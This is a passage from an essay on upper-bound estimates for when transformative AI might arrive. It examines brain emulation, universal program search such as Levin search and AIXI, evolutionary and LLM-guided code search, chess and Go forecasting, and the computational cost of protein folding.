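Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Correcting the software's tracing of the neurons took 33 person-years. A year later another team released a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons in all.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model with very few assumptions. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. A connection's strength depends on how many synapses the map shows, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on the chemical the neuron probably releases. The team fitted only one number, a strength shared by every synapse, which they set so that strong stimulation of sugar-sensing neurons made a feeding neuron fire at 80% of its maximum. They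 then compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on feeding and grooming, and 91% matched the results.

This is good evidence that structure can reveal function, at least for circuits that pass a signal from the senses to the muscles. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the fly's behaviour. As Schons points out, the model doesn't fly, socialize or sing. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas real ones are active all the time, and it has no hormones or learning.

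The largest detailed map of mammalian brain tissue, published by the MICrONS consortium in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. By the time it was published, people had fully checked about 1,700 of the axons, the fibres that carry signals away from neurons. Before cutting up the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so scientists can test rules for inferring what a cell does from its shape and connections.

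A second result from 2025 suggests there may be an easier route. Eric Wang and colleagues trained an artificial network on 900 minutes of recordings from mouse visual cortex, and it predicted how the neurons would respond to new videos without using the wiring diagram. Learned programs similarly overtook physical simulation in protein folding. But the network models responses to images, and may not behave like a mouse's brain in other conditions.

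### Simulations the size of a human brain

Researchers have already simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. The model took 65 to 119 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

The connections came from magnetic resonance scans of a living person, which divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide. The team knew roughly how strongly the cubes were linked to one another, but had to guess which neurons were connected. They also used about 560 synapses per neuron, at most a fifth as many as in a real brain. To test the model, they adjusted it to match a brain scan taken while the person looked at pictures, and its activity correlated with the scan at 0.75 across the cortex. Such a scan measures blood flow averaged over hundreds of thousands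 of neurons, so many different networks could match it equally well.

Two other large simulations have similar limits. A Japanese group simulated a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses on the K computer, 578 times slower than real time. They compared its firing rates with those of animals and reproduced a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions presented a more detailed simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Nobody has mapped every synapse in a mouse cortex, so they too had to fill in the wiring from statistics.

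These projects show that the computers are nearly big enough, but none of them had an accurate map of a brain, so they provide almost no evidence about whether such a map would produce thought.

### The Human Brain Project

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said in a public talk that scientists could build a model of the human brain within ten years. He already led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which was simulating rat cortex. In 2013 the European Union began the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme inspired by his plan, with a proposed budget of around €1 billion. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its aims and management. The organizers then changed the leadership and shifted the emphasis from one large simulation to shared tools.

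The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced detailed brain atlases, a data and computing service called EBRAINS, and computers with circuits modelled on neurons, but no simulated human brain.

Blue Brain's largest recent model covers part of a rat's cortex. It has 14.2 billion synapses and 4.2 million neurons, about one twenty-thousandth of the number of neurons in a human brain. Markram's group had no wiring diagram to copy, so they placed neurons at the densities anatomists had measured, connected those whose branches came close together, and removed connections until the totals looked right. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac's criticism that this method produces connections that are realistic only in a statistical sense. They add that different combinations of settings can produce the same activity, so a match with experiments doesn't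 show that the model's mechanism is right.

Markram's group could not have kept the promise of 2009 even with a faster supercomputer, because it lacked the map that the method requires. No such map of a human brain exists yet. The largest piece anyone has imaged in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, and the first release included 104 that experts had checked.

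### The price of a scan

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated what it would take to map a mouse brain of 70 million neurons. As Schons reports, imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 to $300 million. Correcting the software's tracing of the neurons by hand would cost another $7 to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. The whole project might take 17 years.

Schons now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough, because of three advances. Chemists can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so cheaper light microscopes can resolve synapses. Protein labels can give each neuron its own combination of colours, which helps match up its fragments. And PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, lets people check about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of human work, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take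 7.4 million hours. At $10 an hour, the rate Zanichelli and colleagues give for outsourced work, the checking would cost about $74 million. That would leave little of the budget for imaging, so the plan needs light microscopes to work at a scale nobody has tried.

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in about four years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so imaging it in the same time would take 48,000 microscopes. If each costs $10 million to buy and another $10 million to maintain, the imaging would cost about $1 trillion, close to what the world now spends in a year on equipment for AI. Checking at PATHFINDER's speed would add about $180 billion. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of all the digital storage in the world in 2025, although compression could shrink them more than a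 hundredfold.

These sums are enormous but far below the $100 trillion that Cotra's short-horizon anchor would have cost in 2020, so emulation looks like a fairly tight bound in monetary terms.

The estimate leaves out the research needed to interpret the scan. Scientists can't record every neuron in a living human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues think they never will. Scientists would instead have to learn from worms, fish and flies how a cell's structure determines its behaviour, and then apply those rules to people. One promising sign is that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. But nobody has a cost or a timetable for discovering the remaining rules, and without a timetable there is no upper bound on the date.

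### Hanson's case that emulations would come first

Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that emulations could well arrive before any other human-level AI. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he compares emulating a brain to moving old software to a new machine. When a program is large and nobody remembers how it works, writing an emulator is often easier than rewriting the program. Hanson sees brains as the most extreme case of such software, so he thinks copying them should be easier than designing a replacement.

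Hanson also expected slow progress from the designers. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come toward human ability in the previous twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10%. At that rate the rest would take two to four centuries, while he thought emulation might take about one.

The prediction looks poor now. Language models complete software tasks that take people hours, while the best emulations can't reproduce everything a worm does. Hanson assumed in his survey that each speciality would keep its own slow pace, but a single method, training large networks on large amounts of data, improved many of them at once. Emulating a brain also differs from emulating old software because programmers can read the old processor's manual, while neuroscientists are still working out how a neuron works.

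Emulation can still serve as an upper bound even if artificial networks produce transformative AI first. It could succeed even if artificial networks never matched people, so it remains a useful argument against someone who believes they never will. Schons expects a human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades, but given the slow progress on emulating worms, it would be reasonable to allow several more decades.

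But that forecast already relies on AI. Neural networks trace the neurons in every recent map, and better networks account for much of the fall in expected costs. If future AI systems also have to work out the rules that turn a scan into a working brain, emulation will arrive after the transformative AI whose latest arrival date it was supposed to set.

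## Searching through all possible programs

Rerunning evolution requires a space of possible brains to search, and emulating a brain requires rules for interpreting a scan, but nobody yet knows how to provide either. Searching through every possible computer program requires no biology. A program is a string of bits, so there are finitely many programs of each length. If any program would amount to a transformative AI, an engineer who tries them in order of length should eventually reach it.

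In practice, if the engineer waits for each program to finish before starting the next, the search will get stuck on the first one that runs forever. No general method can identify all such programs in advance. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a way around this, which is to run all the programs side by side and give the shorter ones more time.

### Levin's universal search

Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a version that runs on an ordinary computer:

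1. Start with a budget of T = 2 steps.
2. Take every program up to log₂ T bits long, and run each one for T × 2^−l steps, where l is its length in bits.
3. Test the output of any program that finishes. If it passes, stop.
4. Otherwise double T and go back to the second step.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. With a budget of 1,024 steps, a 3-bit program runs for 128 steps and a 10-bit program runs for one.

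To work out the cost, suppose that some solution is L bits long and takes t* steps to run and test. Levin search uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another, and in any such code the shares 2^−l add up to at most 1. A round with budget T therefore takes at most T steps, and all the rounds so far take 2 + 4 + … + T, which is less than 2T. The solution finishes in the first round in which its share, T × 2^−L, is at least t*. Because T doubles each time, it can overshoot by at most a factor of two, so

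$$\text{total steps} < 2T < 4 \times 2^{L} \times t^*$$

Chedid's figure is half as large because he assumes the last budget is exactly enough. Nobody has to know the solution or its length beforehand. If a 20-bit program solves the problem in a thousand steps, the search takes at most about four billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

Suppose L is 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. The factor 2^1000 is about 10^301. Even if the solution ran in a single one-FLOP step, the bound would be about 10^260 times the evolution anchor. With the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP, the search would be guaranteed to find such a program only if the program were no longer than about 17 characters. If the program also needed 10^24 FLOP to learn, Cotra's central estimate for a human upbringing, the limit would be about seven characters.

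A thousand bits may also be far too few. The human genome has about 6×10^9 bits, though much of it has nothing to do with the brain. For a program of that length, the factor would have 1.8 billion digits.

### Hutter's algorithm and AIXI

Levin search is slow because it spends nearly all its time on programs that don't solve the problem. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to do most of the searching only once, however large the problem. The user supplies an exact specification, such as a slow program that gives the right answers. The algorithm then runs three processes at once:

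- The first, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all possible mathematical proofs. It looks for proofs that a program matches the specification and finishes within a stated time limit.
- The second, also with 10%, calculates those limits for the current input and keeps track of the lowest.
- The third, with the remaining 80%, runs the program that has the lowest limit so far.

Hutter proves that for every program p with a proof of this kind, the total time on an input x is at most

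$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p\,\text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

Here t_p(x) is the proven limit on p's running time, and the middle term contains the time needed to calculate that limit. The constants c_p and d_p depend on p but not on x. If there is an undiscovered fast way to multiply matrices, and a proof that it works, Hutter's algorithm would multiply sufficiently large matrices in about five times the proven limit on that method's running time.

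The difficulty is that "sufficiently large" has to be extremely large. The constant c_p grows as 2^m, where m is the length of the proof in bits. A one-page proof of 3,000 characters has 24,000 bits, which makes c_p more than 10^7,200 steps. The other constant, d_p, grows exponentially with the combined length of the program and the formula for its time limit. According to *The New AI*, a refined version can reduce the factor of five to barely more than one, but it still has a huge additive constant.

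Both methods solve problems that somebody has already stated. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI, an agent that receives observations and rewards from an unknown environment and chooses actions. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because the calculation covers infinitely many programs, including some that never stop.

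Hutter therefore constructed a time-bounded form, AIXItl. It considers only candidate programs that have at most l bits and respond within t steps. In each cycle, every candidate proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. It admits only candidates that it has proved never overestimate the reward. Checking all possible proofs of up to m bits takes about m² × 2^m steps at the start, and choosing each action then takes about 2^l × t steps.

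The theorem guarantees that AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as any admitted candidate's, but not that an intelligent candidate exists within the limits. The theorem also doesn't cover a program that might act brilliantly but has no short proof that its estimates are sound. Hutter calls the factor 2^l unreasonably large, and *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) concludes that even simulating the surroundings of one person would make l too large to be practical.

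### Recognising a solution

Levin search needs a test that a computer can run quickly. Some problems have one. For example, a computer can check whether two numbers are the factors of a third by multiplying them. Hutter notes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because good driving is hard to define exactly. His fast algorithm has the same limitation, and he says his theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems. Automating most scientific research is a poorly specified problem.

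A flawed test would be a bigger problem than it sounds, because the search tends to find the shortest program that passes. Suppose the test is an exam of 500 yes-or-no questions. A program that just prints the right answers needs little more than 500 bits. If a program that could work out the answers needed 1,000 bits, the search would normally reach the one that prints them about 2^500 times sooner.

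The engineer could use a much longer exam, or generate new questions each time, but then each check would take more computation, and the search has to make an enormous number of checks. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) points out that a candidate may also pass by luck when a task involves chance, so it has to try several times. AIXItl has no separate test, but somebody still has to decide when it gets a reward.

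### When a valid bound gives a useful date

If somebody supplies a perfect test and a 1,000-bit solution exists, then 10^301 FLOP multiplied by a few times the solution's running time is an upper bound, with a firmer proof than any of the biological anchors have. Even ignoring the running time, this is 274 orders of magnitude more than the largest known training run.

If affordable computation kept growing 3.75-fold a year, the rate from hardware and investment alone, the gap would close in about 480 years, around 2500. But the growth would have to stop long before then because the search would need too much energy. Even at the theoretical minimum of about 10^-19 joules per operation, it would take 10^282 joules. Converting all the ordinary matter in the observable universe into energy would yield about 10^70 joules.

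An upper bound can usefully limit the date only if it requires a modest number of orders of magnitude more computation than people can already perform. The world's energy use gives a rough idea of what counts as modest. People use about 6×10^20 joules a year, enough for 6×10^31 operations on recent chips, or 6×10^39 at the theoretical minimum energy per operation. These figures are about five and thirteen orders of magnitude above the largest training run. Closing a gap of more than five orders of magnitude therefore requires more efficient chips or more energy than the world now uses, and the case for any particular date gets weaker as the gap approaches thirteen.

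The uncertainty about how much computation is required also has to be modest. In Levin search, an error of ten bits in the length of the solution changes this amount a thousandfold, and nobody can estimate the length of an intelligent program to within a million bits.

### Searches that people have run

Prior knowledge can greatly shorten a program search. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber allots time to each program according to its estimated probability, so a good guess about where to look shortens the search. Chedid describes Ray Solomonoff's 1985 proposal to build new programs from solutions to earlier problems. If a 1,000-bit solution consists of ten parts from a library of about a thousand, ten bits are enough to name each part. The search then covers 100 bits instead of 1,000, and the search factor falls from 10^301 to 10^30.

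Evolutionary search also saves computation by keeping partial successes. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang et al., 2020) used it to look for complete learning algorithms. Each program had three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from each example. The programs started empty, and random edits added or changed instructions drawn from 65 high-school-level mathematical operations. In each cycle the computer picked ten programs at random, copied the best with a random change and discarded the oldest program in the population.

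In the main experiment, 10,000 processor cores ran for five days, each testing 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, for a total of 9 to 43 trillion programs. If each core performed ten billion operations a second, the whole search used about 4×10^19 FLOP, which is tiny by this field's standards.

The task was to tell two kinds of object apart in very small pictures. The best program was right 84.06% of the time, compared with 82.22% for a simple neural network that people had designed. In an easier experiment, the search found the standard way of training a two-layer network, which researchers had known since the 1980s. These results were impressive for a search that began with empty programs, but the best methods of 2020 were far better than anything it found.

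The search also had more help than its name suggests. Real and colleagues chose the three-part structure, included operations on whole matrices, and supplied thousands of labelled pictures as a test. For the easier experiment, they allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs. By a rough count, the reinvented program takes about 200 bits to write with the full set of operations and memory locations, and about 120 with the reduced set. The reduced set would therefore make a blind search about 10^24 times shorter.

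*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) replaced random edits with suggestions from language models. The user supplies a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and code that scores new versions. A model reads some of the earlier programs with their scores and proposes a change. The system then runs the user's code to score the result and saves promising versions in a database for later rounds. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, worked similarly with smaller models.

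| System | Candidates per search | Source of changes | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | About 10^13 | Random edits | Empty programs |
| FunSearch | Millions | Small language models trained on code | One function in a larger program |
| AlphaEvolve | Thousands | Google's Gemini 2.0 models | A complete program |

The tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. AlphaEvolve tests so few candidates that it can spend about 100 hours of computing on each one. At that rate, testing several thousand candidates would take several hundred thousand hours of computing.

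AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method of its type that had been the best since 1969. The solution took 15 successive changes to the starting program. If each change had a 1% chance of being right, guessing all 15 at once would take about 10^30 attempts, whereas finding them one at a time would take about 1,500. The second figure assumes that the score improves after every correct change, which is often false. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also cut Gemini's training time by 1% by speeding up part of the training code.

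The number of candidates doesn't include the computation used to train the language models or the human work behind the text they learned from. Results got worse when Novikov and colleagues used only a small model, and also when every proposal started from the original program, so both the model's knowledge and building on earlier improvements mattered.

*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that builds on AlphaEvolve's method, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. In 2026, Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, announced that any Google Cloud customer could use AlphaEvolve. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to software that computes on encrypted data, again with expert instructions, starting code and an automatic score.

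None of these searches can be used to estimate how much computation transformative AI would require, because each had a score that a computer could calculate, and nobody has written one for automating research in general. AlphaEvolve's designers exclude tasks that require experiments by hand. Even in mathematics, writing the score can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

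## Chess and Go: one brute-force forecast that worked and one that misled

In chess, unlike in research, a computer can always check who has won. Players also have ratings, so programmers could measure how much extra computation improved a program's play years before any machine played at champion level. This makes chess the best-documented case of people forecasting a date with a brute-force method and then finding out whether they were right.

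### Shannon's two procedures

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described two ways for a computer to choose a move in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The first plays perfectly. The computer follows every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, then works backward to find the move that guarantees the best result. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give 10^120. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one sequence every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. (His own figures imply about 10^106.)

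A machine could instead look up the right move in a list of every possible position, of which Shannon estimated there are roughly 10^43. Programmers have since compiled such lists for positions with up to seven pieces, which take up 140 terabytes according to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Either method would play at least as well as any champion, so both are valid upper bounds. Like the search through all possible programs, they need far too much computation or memory to give a useful date.

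Shannon's second procedure looks only a few moves ahead and estimates who is winning. His scoring rule counted a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small adjustments for weak pawns and the number of moves available. The computer scores every position at the end of its search and works backward, assuming each side will pick its best move. Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about 10^9 positions, which takes over 16 minutes at a microsecond each.

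Shannon expected this simple version to play badly. He proposed skipping obviously pointless moves and following captures and checks further, because counting pieces halfway through an exchange of queens gives a misleading score. The procedure was computationally feasible, but nobody knew how far ahead it would have to look to beat a champion.

### The prediction of 1957

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, says they announced this at a meeting in 1957 and published it the next year. Their evidence, given in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), was that computers were already designing small electric motors, composing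 music and playing a fair game of checkers, and that several had been programmed with the rudiments of chess.

None of this indicated how much chess programs had to improve, or what would improve them. According to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), no program played as well as an average tournament player until MacHack-6 in about 1966.

### What another level of search was worth

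Chess ratings make it possible to put a number on such improvements. A player rated D points above an opponent should score, on average, a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

of the available points, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points corresponds to a score of about 76%.

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had his chess machine, Belle, play twenty-game matches against an identical machine that searched one ply deeper. A ply is one move by one player. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which implies a gap of about 240 rating points. The four-ply version scored 5.5 against the five-ply version, which implies a gap of about 170. With only twenty games per match, either figure could easily be wrong by a hundred points.

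Thompson then played versions searching between four and nine plies against one another. The gains from deeper search began to shrink above a rating of about 2,000 (expert level). He still roughly estimated that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title.

Researchers also knew how much computation each extra ply required. One strong reply is enough to reject a bad move, so a program can skip the other replies. Hsu and colleagues explain that with this shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, an extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about six instead of 38. They estimated that each extra ply added about 200 rating points. Doubling a computer's speed therefore added about 77 points.

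Hsu and colleagues had built Deep Thought, which examined 750,000 positions a second and performed at a rating above 2,600. They were planning a successor that would examine a billion positions a second. A thousandfold increase in speed allows a search nearly four plies deeper, and they projected a rating of 3,400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record. They thought the machine might win "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov conceded that it might beat ordinary grandmasters, but not Karpov or himself.

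In 1986 David Levy, an international master who also wrote about computer chess, plotted program ratings against year instead of search speed. He extended the trend from 1967 to 1985 up to world-champion level, which gave 1994. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a discussion on an early internet forum, describes his graph and a survey of 43 computer scientists and strong players at a 1989 tournament. The median answer was about 2000 and the mean was 2005, leaving out those who answered "never". Levy himself answered 2014, twenty years later than the date from his graph.

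He had some reason to doubt the graph. In 1984 he had beaten Cray Blitz, a program of about his own strength, 4–0 because he knew how to exploit its weaknesses. That year, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, had answered 2000 in the survey but changed his estimate to between 2010 and 2020 during the 1993 discussion. His program could not evaluate whether an isolated passed pawn would win the game or become a burden, and no feasible search could go deep enough to settle it.

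### Deep Blue against the forecasts

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives the machine's sustained speed as 200 million positions a second, spread over 480 custom chips. Deep Blue searched about 12 plies along ordinary lines, which was the lower end of Thompson's estimate, and up to about 40 where the moves were forced.

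| Forecaster | Basis | Date given | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | General progress in AI | By 1967 | 30 years too early |
| Levy, 1986 | Trend in program ratings | 1994 | 3 years too early |
| Survey, 1989 | Individual judgment | Median about 2000 | 3 years too late |
| Hsu and colleagues, 1990 | Rating gained from search speed | Perhaps 1992 | 5 years too early |
| Hyatt, 1993 | Gaps in chess knowledge | 2010 to 2020 | 13 to 23 years too late |

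The two forecasts from measured trends predicted the date well, but the relation between speed and strength was less reliable. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the planned speed. At that speed, the 1990 rule gives it a rating of about 3,220, which is 320 points above Kasparov's and implies a score of about 5.2 out of 6. The actual score implies a lead of about 60 points. Six games can't measure a rating accurately, but an earlier version of Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. Levy (1997) concluded only that the machine belonged among the world's top four players.

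Kasparov found the machine's weaknesses during the 1996 match and won, so Hsu's team put chess knowledge ahead of speed for the rematch. They built as much of that knowledge as they could into the chips, made its weights adjustable, and changed some of them between games. With speed alone, they might have taken longer to win.

However, an error of this size moves the date by only five to seven years. At 77 points per doubling of speed, a machine overestimated by 260 points needs about three and a half more doublings, and computers were doubling in speed every eighteen months to two years.

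### Running modern programs on old computers

Deep Blue used far more computation than necessary. Hsu reports in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* that just one of its 480 chips appeared to play like a strong grandmaster. When Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, was preparing to play a computer in 2001, he analysed the 1997 games with a commercial program on his laptop and was shocked to find that the program played better than Deep Blue.

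*Measuring hardware overhang*, from 2020, describes a more systematic test. It used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs of the previous decade, and simulated slower computers by limiting how many positions the program could search. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level at about 68 million instructions a second, the speed of a 486 personal computer from 1994. A 2021 repeat of the test, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used measured speeds on old processors and moved the date to 1997. The chess programs of the time, running on the personal computers of the time, didn't reach that level until about 2006. By these estimates, better algorithms saved two to three orders of magnitude of computation, or about ten years.

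That compares Stockfish with other programs on home computers, but the saving is larger compared with Deep Blue. Moravec rated Deep Blue's chips as equal to a general-purpose computer running 3×10^12 instructions a second, and Hsu's figure is 8×10^12. By the first test's estimate, Stockfish needed 40,000 to 120,000 times less computing power. The Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976 could run about 80 million instructions a second, so a laboratory with a modern program might have had a champion-level machine about twenty years before Deep Blue. The 2021 estimate would put that machine in the 1980s.

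These are estimates for simulated hardware. Nobody ran the matches on a Cray, and the first test didn't limit memory to what old machines had. Nobody had such a program in 1976 partly because developing one takes modern computers. Stockfish's developers test each change to the code by playing thousands of fast games. An old machine might have been fast enough to run the finished program but much too slow for this testing.

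Algorithms have kept improving since. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needs about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well, at least in very fast games. That is a gain of about 1.5-fold a year. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster between 2013 and 2021.

The 2021 test also measured the diminishing returns to extra computation. Stockfish played itself at a series of speeds, each half the previous one. The table shows every third result.

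| Positions searched per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1,903 | |
| 34,100 | 2,716 | 271 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 105 |
| 2.2 million | 3,240 | 70 |
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 21 |

Matches between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences in strength, and in another program, Houdini 3, the decline came later. But Thompson's results also show a decline, as does *The new chess world champion* (2014), which puts the gain from a doubling at 50 points in about 2004 and 30 points ten years later. Someone who measured only weak programs and assumed a constant gain would have expected a computer champion too soon.

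### Why Go looked a century away

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points and try to surround territory. A player typically has about 250 legal moves. The bigger problem for Shannon's method is that Go has no good simple scoring rule. All stones have the same value, and a group's survival can depend on fights that take dozens of moves to settle. A program that looks a few moves ahead therefore reaches positions it can't evaluate, and looking one move further doesn't help much.

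Some researchers saw this as an advantage. According to *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), David Wilkins was due to argue that Go was a better subject for AI research than chess. He also planned to propose a tournament in which people couldn't tailor the scoring rules by hand, so that programs would have to learn.

In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat people at Go. A brute-force calculation can give roughly that answer. Suppose pruning reduces Go's 250 moves to about 16 per ply, as it reduces the 38 in chess to about six. A 12-ply search then covers about 100,000 times as many positions in Go as in chess. That is 17 doublings of speed, or about 25 years from 1997 if speed doubles every eighteen months. If the lack of a scoring rule means the program must look 24 plies ahead in Go,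 the factor becomes 3×10^19 and the wait is about 97 years.

The choice of 24 plies is arbitrary, and it adds seventy years to the forecast. In chess, Thompson's matches had given programmers some idea of the search depth they needed. Nobody had a comparable measurement for Go, because the best programs were weak and deeper search did not reliably improve them.

From 2006, programmers got around the scoring problem by having the computer play many partly random games from a position to the end, where it could count the territory. The computer then favoured the moves that led to more wins. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, did improve steadily with more computation. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs were gaining about one grade of strength a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. Rémi Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone had just beaten a professional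 after receiving a four-stone head start, also guessed ten years, though he disliked making predictions.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 the following March. DeepMind trained one neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions, and then improved it through play against itself. A second network learned to estimate who would win from 30 million positions taken from self-play games. The first network narrowed the search to promising moves, and the second supplied the scoring rule that nobody had been able to write. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

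Each position took much more computation, however. The version that played Fan Hui used 176 graphics processors, which together could perform perhaps a hundred times as many operations a second as Deep Blue. A learned scoring rule made Go at this level feasible with the hardware of 2015, but not with that of 1997.

The forecasts of a century and a decade were both correct as upper bounds. The century forecast misled people who took it as a best estimate, because it assumed a search without a scoring rule and left out the chance that a program could learn one. The 2014 forecasts came much closer because by then Go also had a record of steady improvement to extrapolate.

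### What made the chess forecast accurate

Hsu and colleagues could predict the arrival of a champion-level machine to within five years because they had measured the gain from extra computation on existing machines, and Kasparov had a rating on the same scale. Programs' ratings had risen from about 2,000 in 1979 to 2,600 by 1990, largely through faster search. Programs needed only another 300 points, so even a substantial fall in the gain from each doubling of computation would have delayed the result by years rather than decades.

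Few other abilities have performance records like those for chess. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, chose chess for studying software progress because of its unusually long history and clear measures of performance. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he cautioned that it isn't the most relevant subject for future AI. A forecaster can count the operations in a brain-sized network, but has no equivalent of Kasparov's rating to show how much further the trend must continue.

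## Protein folding: simulating the physics and the shortcut that came first

After Deep Blue, IBM chose protein folding as its next problem for a very fast computer. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred of them, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so biologists and drug designers want to know it. They can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from a gene, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that experimenters had found the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, compared with billions of known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) reports that only 35% of human proteins had any entry in the public archive of structures, and that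 many of those entries covered just a fragment of the protein.

### Levinthal's argument

One way to find the shape would be to try every possible one. In *How to Fold Graciously*, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal (1969) estimated that a protein of 150 amino acids has 10^300 possible configurations, or ten settings for each of 300 rotations along the chain. A real protein folds within seconds, so it can pass through at most about 10^8 of them. Karplus (1997) assumes only 100 amino acids, 10^70 shapes and a hundred-billionth of a second per shape, but the search would still take about 10^52 years.

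Levinthal's argument rules out exhaustive search, much as Shannon's count of chess games ruled out perfect play, but it doesn't show that the problem is hopeless. Levinthal himself concluded that short stretches of the chain settle quickly and guide the rest, so proteins don't search at random. He also doubted that the final shape must be the one with the lowest energy. If it isn't, a program that looks for the lowest energy could find the wrong shape.

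Simulating the atoms avoids both difficulties. Real proteins show that there is a fast route from chain to shape, and a computer that reproduced the forces accurately would follow the same route without anyone knowing it in advance.

### The cost of following every atom

In molecular dynamics, a computer places the protein in simulated water, calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Chemical bonds vibrate so fast that each step can cover only about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). Simulating a protein that folds in 10 microseconds therefore takes about 10^10 steps, while one that folds in a millisecond takes 10^12 and one that folds in a second takes 10^15.

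Meiron, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *High Performance Biocomputation*, a report by the JASON group of scientific advisers to the US government, reprint IBM's estimate of the total. A protein and its water contain about 32,000 atoms, which makes about 10^9 pairs. If the force between each pair takes 1,000 instructions, then 100 microseconds of folding requires

$$10^{9} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{11} = 10^{23} \text{ instructions}$$

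A computer running at a petaflop, 10^15 operations per second, would need about three years.

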